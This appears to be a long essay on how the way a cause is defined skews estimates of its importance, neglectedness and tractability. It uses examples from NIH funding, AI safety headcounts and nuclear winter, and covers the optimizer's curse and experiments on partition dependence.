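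Chuzeville models what might happen if much more money arrives. In the central scenario, funders want to give strict AI safety $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times the 2025 baseline, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well. The field can't absorb the full annual amount until 2033. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about company valuations and donors' plans, and Chuzeville doesn't offer them as a forecast. But if funding grows faster than the number of usable projects, the next dollar may sit unspent for years, and a neglectedness estimate that divides by current spending wouldn't reflect that delay.

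Money per person is even less informative for agent foundations. Doubling that field would take eight more people, while doubling AI safety as a whole would take about 1,100. If the two doublings reduced the risk from AI equally, each of the eight would do about 138 times as much good as each of the 1,100, but headcounts don't measure how much either doubling would reduce the risk.

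## Taking importance from a wide definition and spending from a narrow one

Improving institutional decision-making seems enormously important, and very few people seem to work on it. An analyst might judge its importance by asking how much better the world would be if governments and other powerful institutions made much wiser decisions, then judge how neglected it is by counting the people who describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making".

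Auditors, statisticians, economists, civil service trainers and journalists also help institutions make better decisions, though few describe their work that way, and they have already taken many of the easy opportunities. By leaving out spending on their work, the analyst places the field much too early on its curve of diminishing returns. This is the error of *mismatched boundaries*, taking importance from a wide definition of a problem and spending from a narrow one.

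### The size of the error

With mismatched boundaries, the estimate of marginal value is

wide importance × tractability ÷ narrow spending.

An estimate for the wide problem should divide by wide spending, so the mismatched figure is too high by a factor of wide spending ÷ narrow spending. An estimate for the narrow problem should start from narrow importance. If both problems are equally tractable, the mismatched figure is too high by a factor of wide importance ÷ narrow importance, which is one divided by the narrow problem's share of the wide problem's importance.

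Suppose that 100,000 people do work that improves institutional decisions, and 100 of them use that label for it. Solving the whole problem would be worth 1,000 units, and the methods those 100 people use could achieve at most 2% of that. Doubling the effort spent on the whole problem would solve 10% of it, and the same is true of the part that those methods can solve.

| | Importance | People | Value of one more person |
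|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| What the labelled group could solve | 20 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Mismatched boundaries | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

The mismatched figure is 1,000 times too high for the whole problem and 50 times too high for the labelled group. These errors are 6 points and 3.4 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. The labelled group is still a good choice in this example, since one more person working there does 20 times as much good as one more person's work spread across the whole field.

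The same thing happens when someone compares the whole danger from AI with the staff of one research agenda. Suppose that AI poses a 10% risk of human extinction, and that doubling the effort on AI safety would remove a tenth of this risk, or one percentage point. With about 1,100 people in the field, each additional person lowers the risk by about 0.0009 percentage points. Dividing by only the eight people in agent foundations gives 0.125 points per person, 138 times as much. That figure is right only if adding eight more people in agent foundations would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%.

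If agent foundations could remove at most a twentieth of the risk, its importance is half a percentage point. Doubling the field would remove a tenth of that half point, so each of the eight new people would lower the risk by about 0.006 percentage points. The mismatched estimate is 20 times too high, but even with the corrected figure, agent foundations looks about seven times as good as AI safety in general.

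An analyst may reply that agent foundations is a rival to the other approaches and might remove the whole risk if it succeeded. The analyst can then use the importance of the whole problem, multiplied by the chance that the other approaches fail. But the tractability estimate still comes from the wide definition. It was that doubling the work of 1,100 people would remove a tenth of the risk, which gives no reason to expect as much from doubling the work of eight.

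### Making the definitions match

One remedy is to define the problem by the work the analyst has counted. For institutional decision-making, the problem becomes whatever those 100 people could solve with their methods, so importance falls from 1,000 to 20. Similarly, if an analyst counts only researchers who study the likely effects of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own development, the matching problem is to understand those effects. Solving that problem is worth less than preparing the whole world for them.

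The analyst could instead keep the wide importance and count everyone whose work contributes, which gives 0.001 per person. Or the analyst could keep the wide importance and the small headcount but lower the tractability. Doubling the labelled group would solve 10% of the 2% of the problem that it can reach, or 0.2% of the whole problem. One more person is then worth 1,000 × 0.002 ÷ 100 = 0.02, the same as under the narrow definition.

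Counting everyone gives a lower figure because that figure is an average over all the work. For someone who plans to join the labelled group, 0.02 is the better estimate unless auditors and economists would soon carry out the same projects. In that case, 0.001 is better.

An analyst should make only one of these corrections. Making both would cut importance to 20 and tractability to 0.2%, giving 0.0004, which is 50 times too low for the labelled group.

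The opposite mismatch, taking importance from a narrow definition and spending from a wide one, makes good opportunities look crowded. When fracking was new, it opened deposits that conventional wells couldn't reach. A person who looked at decades of spending on conventional drilling might have overlooked those deposits and concluded that little easily accessible oil and gas remained. Ignoring conventional drilling altogether would also have been wrong, because it had already emptied some deposits. A consistent estimate would compare spending on fracking with the value of the deposits that only fracking could reach.

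### Direct and indirect effort

According to 80,000 Hours, ageing contributes in some way to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. It has few research institutes of its own but benefits from a great deal of other biomedical research. Comparing all that ill health with the budgets of those few institutes alone would be a serious mismatch.

80,000 Hours counts only direct effort when it scores neglectedness. It accounts for *indirect effort*, work that helps unintentionally, when it scores solvability. If most of the useful work is indirect, doubling direct effort should solve only a small share of the problem.

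We can calculate how small. Let D be direct effort, I indirect effort, and w the usefulness of a unit of indirect effort compared with a unit of direct effort. The effective effort on the problem is D + wI. If returns to effective effort are logarithmic, and doubling it would solve a share T of the problem, one more unit of direct effort is worth

importance × T ÷ (D + wI).

An analyst who counts only direct effort divides by D instead. The answer is still right if the analyst also multiplies tractability by D/(D + wI), because D then cancels:

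importance × T × D/(D + wI) ÷ D = importance × T ÷ (D + wI).

Suppose that D is 10, I is 1,000 and w is 0.1. Effective effort is 10 + 100 = 110, so D/(D + wI) is 10/110, or one-eleventh. If doubling all the effective effort would solve 10% of the problem, the analyst should use a tractability of one-eleventh of that, or about 0.9%.

The correction is large because doubling direct effort from 10 to 20 raises effective effort by only 9%, from 110 to 120. On the logarithmic curve, that increase would solve about 1.3% of the problem. This is slightly more than 0.9% because returns hardly diminish over such a small increase, but the difference is only 0.3 points on 80,000 Hours' scale.

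In a field like this, the amount of direct effort barely affects the value of an extra unit. If direct effort fell from 10 to 1, the problem would look ten times as neglected, but effective effort would fall only from 110 to 101, so an extra unit would be worth only 9% more.

An analyst who takes tractability from a rule of thumb loses the correction. Some people argue that tractability varies little between problems, so they might assume that doubling effort solves 10% of almost any problem. That could be a reasonable guess about doubling all the relevant effort. But combining it with direct effort alone gives an estimate of importance × 0.1 ÷ 10 instead of importance × 0.1 ÷ 110, which is 11 times too high, an error of about two points. Dividing by effective effort avoids this error, as does reducing tractability before dividing by direct effort.

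80,000 Hours notes that a weighted total of effort should give roughly the same answer as its own method if the analyst uses the total consistently for both neglectedness and solvability. The weight, w, is hard to choose. With the same D and I, the correction is 2 if w is 0.01, 11 if w is 0.1 and 51 if w is 0.5. An analyst who estimates solvability directly doesn't have to state a weight, but still has to judge how much the indirect work has already achieved.

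US spending on ageing illustrates how large the correction might be. *Increase NIA Division of Aging Biology Funding to $1 Billion (FY27)*, a petition by Wintle, puts the division's budget at roughly $346 million. The division is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, which had $48.5 billion for the 2025 financial year according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). If an average dollar spent elsewhere in the NIH did a tenth as much against ageing as a dollar spent in the division, the correction would be about 15, and if it did a hundredth as much, the correction would be 2.4.

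The formula also assumes that indirect work uses up opportunities that direct work could have taken. This happens when a biologist studying cancer answers a question about ageing. But a new laboratory technique that makes ageing research cheaper could raise the value of another dollar of direct effort. Since biomedical research does both, a correction that treats all of it as competing with direct work may be too large.

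### How relevant work goes uncounted

People often miss relevant work because they count only one method, usually the one that shares its name with the problem. Jessup, Balbus and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change, Human Health, and Biomedical Research*, show how much this can matter. They reviewed the nearly 53,000 awards that NIH made in 2008 and sorted those relevant to the health effects of climate change as follows.

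| Relevance to climate change and health | Projects |
|---|---|
| Studied health in relation to climate change or year-to-year variability | 7 |
| Studied how heat, rainfall, ultraviolet light or similar factors affect health | 85 |
| Studied health problems that climate probably affects, without examining climate | 706 |

Someone who compares all the harm that climate change might do to health with only the projects in the first row will count seven projects. Counting all three rows gives 798, or 114 times as many. A study of asthma may help people in a warmer world, but probably less than one designed for that purpose, so neither total is right if the goal is to reduce the harm from climate change. If a project in the second row is worth half as much as one in the first, and a project in the third row a twentieth as much, the effective total is about 85. These weights are guesses, but if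 they are right, counting only seven projects makes the field look about 12 times as neglected as it is.

Even the number of closely related projects depends on a disputed boundary. NIH had traditionally included research on ultraviolet light and skin cancer in its climate portfolio, although scientists don't generally consider such cancers a consequence of climate change. Without these studies, the first two rows would contain 59 projects instead of 92.

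Analysts can also miss money from funders they don't know. They usually know the organisations in their own country and professional circle best, so the risk is greatest when those organisations provide only a small part of the total. Current spending also leaves out past and future work. If earlier researchers tried an approach and gave up, spending may be low now even though the easy opportunities have gone. If a problem is quickly attracting attention, other funders may take today's opportunities before a new project starts.

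Worldwide totals are hard to find, so analysts often compare problems by part of the spending on them, such as one country's budget in one year. This gives the right ratio between two problems only if that part is the same fraction of the total spending on each. If it is half of the spending on one problem and 5% of the spending on the other, the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten.

Research on cancer and tuberculosis shows how this happens. NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2020) lists $6.52 billion for cancer and $488 million for tuberculosis in 2019, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Coefficient Giving's worldwide figures, over $80 billion and $800 million, give a ratio of 100 to 1. The figures may cover different years, but they suggest that NIH pays for more than half of the world's tuberculosis research and less than a tenth of its cancer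 research. A comparison based on NIH alone would understate the difference in neglectedness by a factor of seven or eight.

Counting only part of a problem's importance can mislead in the same way. NIH lists American deaths in 2017 beside its spending figures for 2019. It spent $196 million on malaria, which is listed with 14 deaths, and $1,099 million on diabetes, which is listed with 270,702. By these figures, malaria received about $14 million per death and diabetes about $4,100, a ratio of over 3,000, but the death counts leave out almost everyone who dies of malaria, because they live outside the United States. The research is meant to help them too. NIH warns that analysts should judge the burden of disease by several measures, chosen to suit each disease.

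### One dollar in several categories

NIH's spending figures are among the most detailed available, but they count a project's full cost in every category it fits. The Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization system assigns categories with software that compares each project's description with a list of terms for each category. NIH gives the example of an imaginary project called "Depression in older men with diabetes", which could fall under depression, ageing, mental health and diabetes. If the project cost $1 million, it would add $1 million to each of the four totals.

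NIH's current table, *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026), has 332 categories, and a project can still appear in more than one. NIH doesn't budget by category, so the figures show what it has already funded, not what it set aside for each disease.

The totals therefore can't be added together. In 2019, six of the largest categories (clinical research, genetics, prevention, neurosciences, biotechnology and brain disorders) came to $58.9 billion, more than NIH's entire appropriation six years later. Some categories also lie completely inside others. The $6,520 million for cancer in 2019 included all of the $709 million for breast cancer.

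Dementia research shows how large a partial overlap can be. Hodes, Koroshetz and Kelley, who presented NIH's figures to a National Academies committee, list these totals for 2022:

| Category | Spending in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | $3,314m |
| Related dementias | $730m |
| Sum of the two | $4,044m |
| Both together, with duplicates removed | $3,514m |

NIH counted $530 million in both categories, which is the difference between the last two rows. Only $200 million went to projects on related dementias that NIH didn't also count as Alzheimer's research. Hodes and Adams (2026) report in *Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias Research Update* that by 2024 the total without duplicates had risen to $3,859 million and spending on related dementias to $931 million.

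An analyst estimating how neglected the related dementias were in 2022 could defend a spending figure of either $730 million or $200 million, and the choice changes the neglectedness score by 1.1 points. The larger figure includes $530 million for shared projects, and it is right if those projects help with related dementias as much as projects devoted to them would. If they help half as much, effective spending is 200 + 530/2 = $465 million. An analyst assessing each disease separately can count the same dollar in both categories, because one project can use up opportunities in both fields, but adding the two totals together would wrongly count that dollar twice.

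In terms of the earlier formula, NIH gives every project in a category a weight of one and every other project a weight of zero. Either weight can be wrong. A study of depression in older men with diabetes probably does less for diabetes than an insulin study that costs the same. A weight of zero can be too low for basic research. NIH explains that research on the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood from entering the brain, affects work on drug delivery, cancer and infections, but might not appear in every category that benefits. Some projects appear in no category.

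The software also misclassifies projects. Jessup and colleagues combined NIH's three climate categories, added some search terms, and found 1,269 projects. Staff at the institutes judged 559 of these (44%) irrelevant to climate and health, and added 86 relevant projects that the software had missed.

Even projects that clearly belong to a category may do little for an analyst's purpose. In *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy*, three senior psychiatrists rated 428 schizophrenia projects funded by NIH's National Institute of Mental Health. All three thought 302 were very unlikely to improve patients' symptoms or quality of life within 20 years. The 30 projects that at least one psychiatrist thought likely to do so received 5.5% of the money.

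Counting only that 5.5% would make schizophrenia research look 18 times as neglected. To keep the definitions consistent, the analyst would also have to limit importance to the benefits patients could get within 20 years. The 5.5% is uncertain because the psychiatrists often disagreed about which projects were likely to help.

Changes in how NIH classifies spending can look like changes in spending. Before 2019, it counted money towards women's health according to the percentage of people studied who were women. In 2019 it began to count the money by scientific relevance, and the total fell from $5,048 million to $4,469 million, although spending on cancer, mental health and ageing all rose that year.

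NIH (2026) changed its method again for the 2025 figures, to reduce double counting across certain funding sources. A project can still count in full under several diseases, but some totals are lower only because of the new method. Where the change affects a category by 2% or more, NIH also gives recalculated totals for 2023 and 2024. It doesn't mention any for earlier years, so a comparison of 2022 with 2025 may show a fall in spending that comes only from the change in method.

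## Making a cause rank higher by widening or narrowing it

An analyst who uses the same definition of a cause to estimate its importance, tractability and spending avoids mismatched boundaries, but may have picked that definition because it gives a high score. Intentionally or not, an analyst can raise a cause's rank by widening it to include huge problems that hardly anyone works on and then underestimating how hard they are, or by splitting a field into many parts and keeping the one with the highest estimate.

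### How far tractability can vary

Tractability is hard to estimate, so analysts often use a rule of thumb. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), Thomas Kwa argues that the most tractable problems people seriously consider are usually no more than 100 times as tractable as the least tractable ones.

Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. If a problem is ten times less tractable and returns are logarithmic, each doubling adds one percentage point, so reaching a 10% chance takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than that on most problems that have a solution, even very hard ones such as starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more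 tractable than the baseline, but such problems are rare among those that are also large and neglected. For most problems, therefore, a doubling adds between 1 and 100 percentage points to the chance of a solution.

On 80,000 Hours' scale, importance can vary by a factor of 100 million and tractability by a factor of 10,000. If Kwa is right, a cause that is 300 times as important as another and equally neglected should usually keep at least a threefold lead once tractability is included.

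Kwa names several exceptions. Returns may be far from logarithmic, as with a pile of rubbish in a garden, where each load takes about the same effort to remove. A problem may have no solution even in theory, or nobody may have a plan for solving it. Both might be true of teleportation.

The range also depends on where people draw the boundary of a problem. One reader of Kwa's post imagined a researcher who will solve AI alignment after 20 years. The researcher's work today counts both as work on alignment and as work on a small sub-problem that will be finished by tomorrow. A dollar spent today does the same good under either description, and past spending is also the same. If solving alignment is worth 7,300 times as much as finishing one day's sub-problem (20 years is about 7,300 days), alignment must be 7,300 times less tractable. Kwa replied that the case for logarithmic returns rests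 on not knowing how hard a problem is, so it doesn't apply when someone knows the work will take 20 years. That is a fair answer, but it limits the rule to problems whose difficulty people can't yet judge, and the rule can't hold for both a problem and every part of it.

### The cause-stuffing pump

The *cause-stuffing pump* is a way to raise a cause's score by applying the hundredfold range to a wider version of that cause.

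1. Start with a cause that scores about the same as its rival.
2. Find other problems nearby that almost nobody works on, and that would together be worth 1,000 times as much as the original cause if someone solved them all. They should fit the cause's general mission, but they can be nearly hopeless.
3. Redraw the boundary to include them. Importance rises about a thousandfold. Neglectedness barely changes, because the new problems bring almost no spending with them.
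4. Cut tractability by a factor of 100, on the grounds that it can't vary by more than that.

The cause now scores 10 times as high as before (1,000 ÷ 100), although an extra dollar would still pay for the same work.

Suppose the original cause is to vaccinate 100 particular people. A clinic has spent $1,000 on this, and another $1,000 would reach ten of them. The analyst then widens the cause to include 100,000 unvaccinated people in an active war zone, whom the clinic cannot reach.

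| | People | Share solved by a doubling | Vaccinations per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cause | 100 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Wider cause, correct tractability | 100,100 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Wider cause, tractability cut by 100 | 100,100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

Another $1,000 still vaccinates ten people, about 0.01% of the new total. Tractability has therefore fallen by a factor of 1,000, exactly offsetting the rise in importance. Because the analyst limits the fall to a factor of 100, the answer is ten times too high, which is two points too high on 80,000 Hours' scale.

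The error can easily be larger. An analyst who took Kwa's range literally would never set tractability below 1%, and would get one vaccination per dollar, which is 100 times too high. Widening the cause by another factor of 1,000 would increase the error further, because the lower limit on tractability would not change. With that limit at 0.1%, the score would be 10,000 times the original. 80,000 Hours' solvability scale goes down to 0.01%, which is just low enough for the first widening but not for the second.

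Kwa's exceptions should rule out this use of the range, since nobody has a plan for reaching the people in the war zone. But the wider cause does have a plan for its first 100 people, so an analyst who looks only at the cause as a whole may miss that an exception applies.

The pump also requires the added problems to be very neglected, and the range is least reliable for such problems. A reader who had studied adaptation to extreme heat for a prize competition told Kwa that they could not find any organisations working on it, so a donor had nowhere to give. A donor could eventually pay people to start some, but the returns to the first few million dollars might look nothing like a logarithmic curve.

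An analyst can make a cause rank higher in this way without intending to. For example, someone defining good preparation for an intelligence explosion might naturally include an ideal division of the resources beyond Earth. That could involve many galaxies, so it would account for nearly all of the cause's importance, and very few people work on it. The analyst might then compare the cause with farm animal welfare and assume that doubling the effort on each would solve at least a hundredth as large a share of the first problem as of the second. But the researchers funded by an extra dollar may have no idea how to influence the use of distant galaxies.

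Even a tiny chance of influencing it may be worth a great deal, but the calculation should then use that tiny chance. The hundredfold limit replaces it with a larger number that nobody has estimated. It would be safer to remove the galaxies from the definition, or to score only the part of the cause that the money would support.

### Why well-chosen narrow problems score higher

Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole, and 80,000 Hours similarly expects improving health in Kenya to look better than improving health in Costa Rica. Both results may be correct. But it is misleading to compare a narrow problem from one field with the whole of another, such as malaria with education. Education may contain something as good as malaria nets, but its score also includes everything else that people spend money on in schools.

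Part of a narrow problem's advantage is real, because a donor who can direct money to the best part of a field does better than the field's spending-weighted average. But the analyst can only estimate how good each part is. The part with the highest estimate has probably been overestimated, so its true lead is likely to be smaller than it appears.

Suppose a field has ten equally good parts, and an analyst estimates each one separately, with a typical error of a factor of three in either direction. The highest estimate will typically be about 5.4 times the true value. On 80,000 Hours' scale, that gives one part a lead of 1.5 points even though it is no better than the other nine.

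The more parts the analyst examines, the more the highest estimate overstates the true value. It is typically 2.5 times too high with three parts and about nine times too high with thirty. Finer divisions also leave less evidence about each part, so each estimate is less accurate. If the typical error for the ten parts were a factor of five, the highest estimate would be about twelve times too high.

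### The optimizer's curse

These figures come from a general result about choosing among uncertain options. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average).

Their simplest example has three options, all with a true value of zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and with ten options the highest averages 1.54. If one standard deviation is an error of a factor of three on a logarithmic scale, the highest of ten estimates is too high by a factor of 3 to the power 1.54, or about 5.4.

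Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Call the option with the highest estimate P, for the analyst's pick, and the option that is truly best B. P's estimate is at least as high as B's, and P's true value is no higher than B's. Therefore

P's estimate − P's true value ≥ B's estimate − B's true value.

B is the same option whatever the errors are, so if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side must therefore average zero or more.

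The overstatement shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then wins on merit more often. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overstates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations on average. They first published this figure as 0.22, then corrected it in 2007 because of an error in their simulation. If the options are two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time and the overstatement falls to 0.21. For parts of a field with a factor-of-three error, a gap of one standard deviation means that each part is three times as good as the next, and the winner looks 1.8 times as good as it is. With a gap of two, each part is nine times as good as the next, and the winner still looks 1.3 times as good as it is.

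Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, a judgment of what values are plausible before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the answer stays to the prior. If the parts of a field typically differ from the middle one by a factor of three, and the estimates are typically off by the same factor, then half of any apparent lead is real on a logarithmic scale. An elevenfold lead shrinks to a factor of √11, or about 3.3. The table applies this method to the part that looks best out of ten.

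| Typical real difference between parts | Apparent lead over a typical part | Lead to expect | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 times | None | 5.4 times |
| Factor of 3 | 11 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| Factor of 10 | 51 times | 25 times | 2.1 times |

So a narrow problem with a large lead may well be better than its field, but usually by less than the estimate suggests.

Ben-Haim objects that the analyst needs a source for the prior. For parts of a single field, the estimates themselves provide some guidance. If ten estimates are no more spread out than their errors alone would make them, the parts may be about equally good. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the history of the idea, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the variation within a group and uses it to adjust each member's estimate.

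An overstated estimate can still lead to the right choice. If all the parts are equally uncertain, the adjustment moves each estimate towards the average by the same proportion, so the part that ranked first still ranks first. The overstatement matters when the analyst compares that part with another cause or with the field as a whole.

Adjusting for error can change the ranking if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the parts of a field typically differ by a factor of three. One part looks eight times as good as a typical part, with an error of a factor of ten, and another looks five times as good, with an error of a factor of two. After adjustment, the first is about 1.5 times as good as a typical part and the second about 3.2 times. Estimates for very small fields tend to have large errors, like the first, because a few people or one grant can change their spending figures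 a lot.

Errors that all the parts share don't add to the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but no plan gains an advantage over the others. In the same way, a mistaken estimate of the total risk from AI wouldn't favour one research agenda over another, though it would still distort a comparison between AI safety and malaria.

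80,000 Hours makes a rougher adjustment of the same kind. Its scores suggest that some problems are 10,000 times as good to work on as others, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large. One reason is that a very high score may come from an unnoticed mistake.

### Real neglect inside a crowded field

Wide definitions can also hide good opportunities, so these errors don't justify always using them. Someone who scores nuclear risk only as a whole may never notice how little of the money goes to nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* puts quality-adjusted spending on preventing nuclear war at billions of dollars a year, so it focuses on a neglected response to the aftermath.

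Nuclear winter may also account for most of the harm from nuclear war. CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), which announces a talk by Brian Toon at Stanford University, says that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people. The effects on the climate and the breakdown of society could together kill ten times as many, mostly through the collapse of agriculture. On those figures, narrowing the problem from nuclear war to its aftermath still covers about 90% of the deaths. If the aftermath received 1% of the spending on nuclear risk, and doubling that 1% would prevent the same share of the aftermath's deaths as doubling all the spending would prevent of the total, a dollar would do about 90 times as much good there as the estimate for the whole field suggests.

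The assumption about doubling needs its own evidence. Storing enough food for a nuclear winter would cost tens of trillions of dollars, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, so funders have a good reason to neglect it. The sunlight-free foods that ALLFED studies look more promising. The figure for deaths is uncertain too. According to the lecture announcement, deaths from blast are relatively easy to calculate but deaths from environmental changes are difficult to predict, so a high estimate of the latter deserves a larger adjustment.

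The narrow definition, reducing the harm from a nuclear winter, also assumes that a major nuclear war has happened, so an analyst has to multiply the problem's importance by the chance of such a war. If that chance were 1% a year, leaving it out would overstate the annual value of the work a hundredfold.

Finding a neglected problem inside a crowded field isn't much evidence on its own that it deserves priority, because nearly every neglected problem is in one. Few people work on farmed shrimp welfare, but a great deal of money goes to animals if the total includes cat and dog shelters. The case for a narrower cause therefore needs evidence other than the spending figure. For lead poisoning, Coefficient Giving points to Bangladesh, where a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric. After the authorities acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.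 That result would suggest that the problem is tractable even if lead were well funded.

A good opportunity in a narrowly defined cause may not last, because new funding makes the cause less neglected. Coefficient Giving's fund for reducing lead exposure spent $42 million in its first year, more than tripling previous philanthropic spending on the problem. A threefold rise in spending lowers a cause's neglectedness score by about one point.

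### Checks a reader can run

Someone reading another person's estimate can look for these errors without redoing the whole analysis.

- Score the same work again under a definition one level wider and one level narrower, with the money going to the same recipient each time. The true value of that money doesn't depend on the label. If the estimate changes, the analyst should be able to explain what makes the recipient better or worse than the rest of the wider field.
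- Compare problems of similar breadth, such as malaria with tuberculosis. If the comparison is between two large fields, choose the best part of each from about the same number of parts. The best of ten equal parts looks about twice as good as the best of three, purely because there were more to choose from.
- Ask where the next dollar would go and what it would pay for. In the vaccination example, none of it would reach the war zone, so the people there shouldn't add to the score.
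- Ask how many definitions the analyst tried. Scoring one project under several labels and reporting the highest result brings back the optimizer's curse, although the effect is weaker if the estimates share most of their inputs.

Some people would compare causes only by what the next dollar would achieve. *Doing good badly*, a summary of two chapters of Michael Plant's doctoral thesis, presents Plant's view that comparing two causes means comparing the best available interventions in each. By that standard, global health is at least as promising as malaria, because every malaria intervention is also a global health intervention. A wider cause can never rank below a narrower one inside it, and the widest possible cause, "doing good", always ties for first place. The comparison is therefore useful only once the analyst names the interventions, and how the causes are labelled then makes little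 difference.

A commenter on the summary replied that interventions other than the best one also matter, because a large donor may use up the opportunities to fund the best one and some people are better suited to other work. Another commenter added that someone starting a charity needs only one good idea, while someone building a community around a cause should care about a wider range. A small donor giving one more dollar and a foundation giving another $100 million may therefore need to make different comparisons.

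In *I and T N are fundamentally different*, Gil proposes judging importance for the whole cause, but tractability and neglectedness for each intervention. The cause's overall tractability and neglectedness would then be only a starting guess. If someone keeps finding neglected and tractable interventions in a cause that looks crowded, they should stop assuming that others have already taken the easy opportunities. This approach would have helped with lead poisoning, but it stops the cause-stuffing pump only if tractability can fall as far as importance rises.

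The check on wider and narrower definitions is easy to apply to agent foundations. Dovetail Research employs five of the eight people McAleese counts in the field, and adding the people working on Arb's related agendas brings the total to between 15 and 51. One more researcher at Dovetail would do the same work whichever group the analyst counts. But Dovetail alone scores 0.4 points higher on neglectedness than the group of eight, and the wider group scores 0.5 to 1.6 points lower. Importance and tractability together would have to be 1.9 to 6.4 times as high for the wider group as for the eight to give the new researcher the same value. An analyst who uses the same importance and tractability for all three definitions will conclude that the new researcher does the most good when counted as part of Dovetail alone.

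## Experiments on how categories change estimates and budgets

Labels can influence even an analyst who does not want to favour a cause. In experiments, people's estimates of probability and value, and the budgets they draw up, often depend on the list of categories they are shown.

### Estimates of probability

The chance that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week is the same as the chance that the hottest day next week will be Sunday. But the first wording suggests two possibilities, yes or no, while the second suggests seven. In four studies from 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people's answers to questions like these leaned towards giving each possibility an equal chance, here 1/2 or 1/7. This is *partition dependence*, the tendency for an estimate or an allocation to change with how the options are divided.

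Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found the same bias towards equal shares in five further studies, both for lists of separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. They suggest that people start by giving every event on the list the same probability, as the principle of indifference recommends, and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it despite their training in probability.

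More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 people in the United States. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, who handled the peer review, calls the replication successful overall. Of its eleven effects, though, only one matched the original in size. Seven went the same way but were smaller, and two were statistically indistinguishable from zero. (Espinosa's summary doesn't classify the eleventh.)

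Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event it describes. Their estimate for a whole category rises when someone *unpacks* it by replacing its name with a list of what it contains. For example, people think death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than death from "natural causes". Doctors at Stanford made the same mistake about a hypothetical emergency patient.

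One explanation is that people take the extra detail as a hint. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to estimate the percentage of couples who have as many children as the last digit of the respondent's phone number. A random digit can't be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. In a study by Laura Macchi and colleagues, however, the average estimates added up to less than 100%. Some people estimated how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others estimated how likely the reverse was.

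Unpacking can also change a judgment of how bad something is, which is closer to an analyst's estimate of importance. Leaf Van Boven and Nicholas Epley asked people how severely an oil refinery should be punished for pollution. People chose a harsher punishment when the description said that the pollution increased "asthma, lung cancer, throat cancer, or all varieties of respiratory diseases" than when it mentioned only "all varieties of respiratory diseases", which includes the other three. A cause may therefore seem more important if its advocates list every harm it would prevent than if they name only the general category.

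### Dividing a budget

*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) argues that people treat both belief and money as scarce resources to spread over a set of possibilities. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) tested this idea on money by asking students at Duke University to divide financial aid among applicants from families with different incomes. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (Xing and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where aid was already hotly debated. Two groups each divided the aid among six income categories, but one group's categories mostly split up the lower incomes and the other's mostly split up the higher ones.

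| Lower incomes split up | Share of aid | Higher incomes split up | Share of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 or less | 32.6% | $75,000 or less | 49.4% |
| $15,000–30,000 | 22.6% | $75,000–85,000 | 22.5% |
| $30,000–45,000 | 17.5% | $85,000–100,000 | 13.7% |
| $45,000–60,000 | 13.2% | $100,000–120,000 | 7.5% |
| $60,000–75,000 | 8.8% | $120,000–145,000 | 4.7% |
| Over $75,000 | 5.3% | Over $145,000 | 2.2% |

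Families with incomes of $75,000 or less received 94.7% of the money from the first group and 49.4% from the second. The figures in the original experiment were nearly the same, at 95.9% and 47.7%. If people had divided the money equally among the categories, these families would have received 83% and 17%, so people favoured poorer applicants, but not nearly enough to cancel the effect of the categories. Participants were told in the instructions that the categories were arbitrary and that they could give 0% or 100% to any category.

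In a second experiment, 98 people saw both sets of categories side by side, and the last digit of their student number determined which set they used. The shares were still 93.0% and 51.7%. Students who received aid themselves had a personal stake in the question, but they were affected as much as the others.

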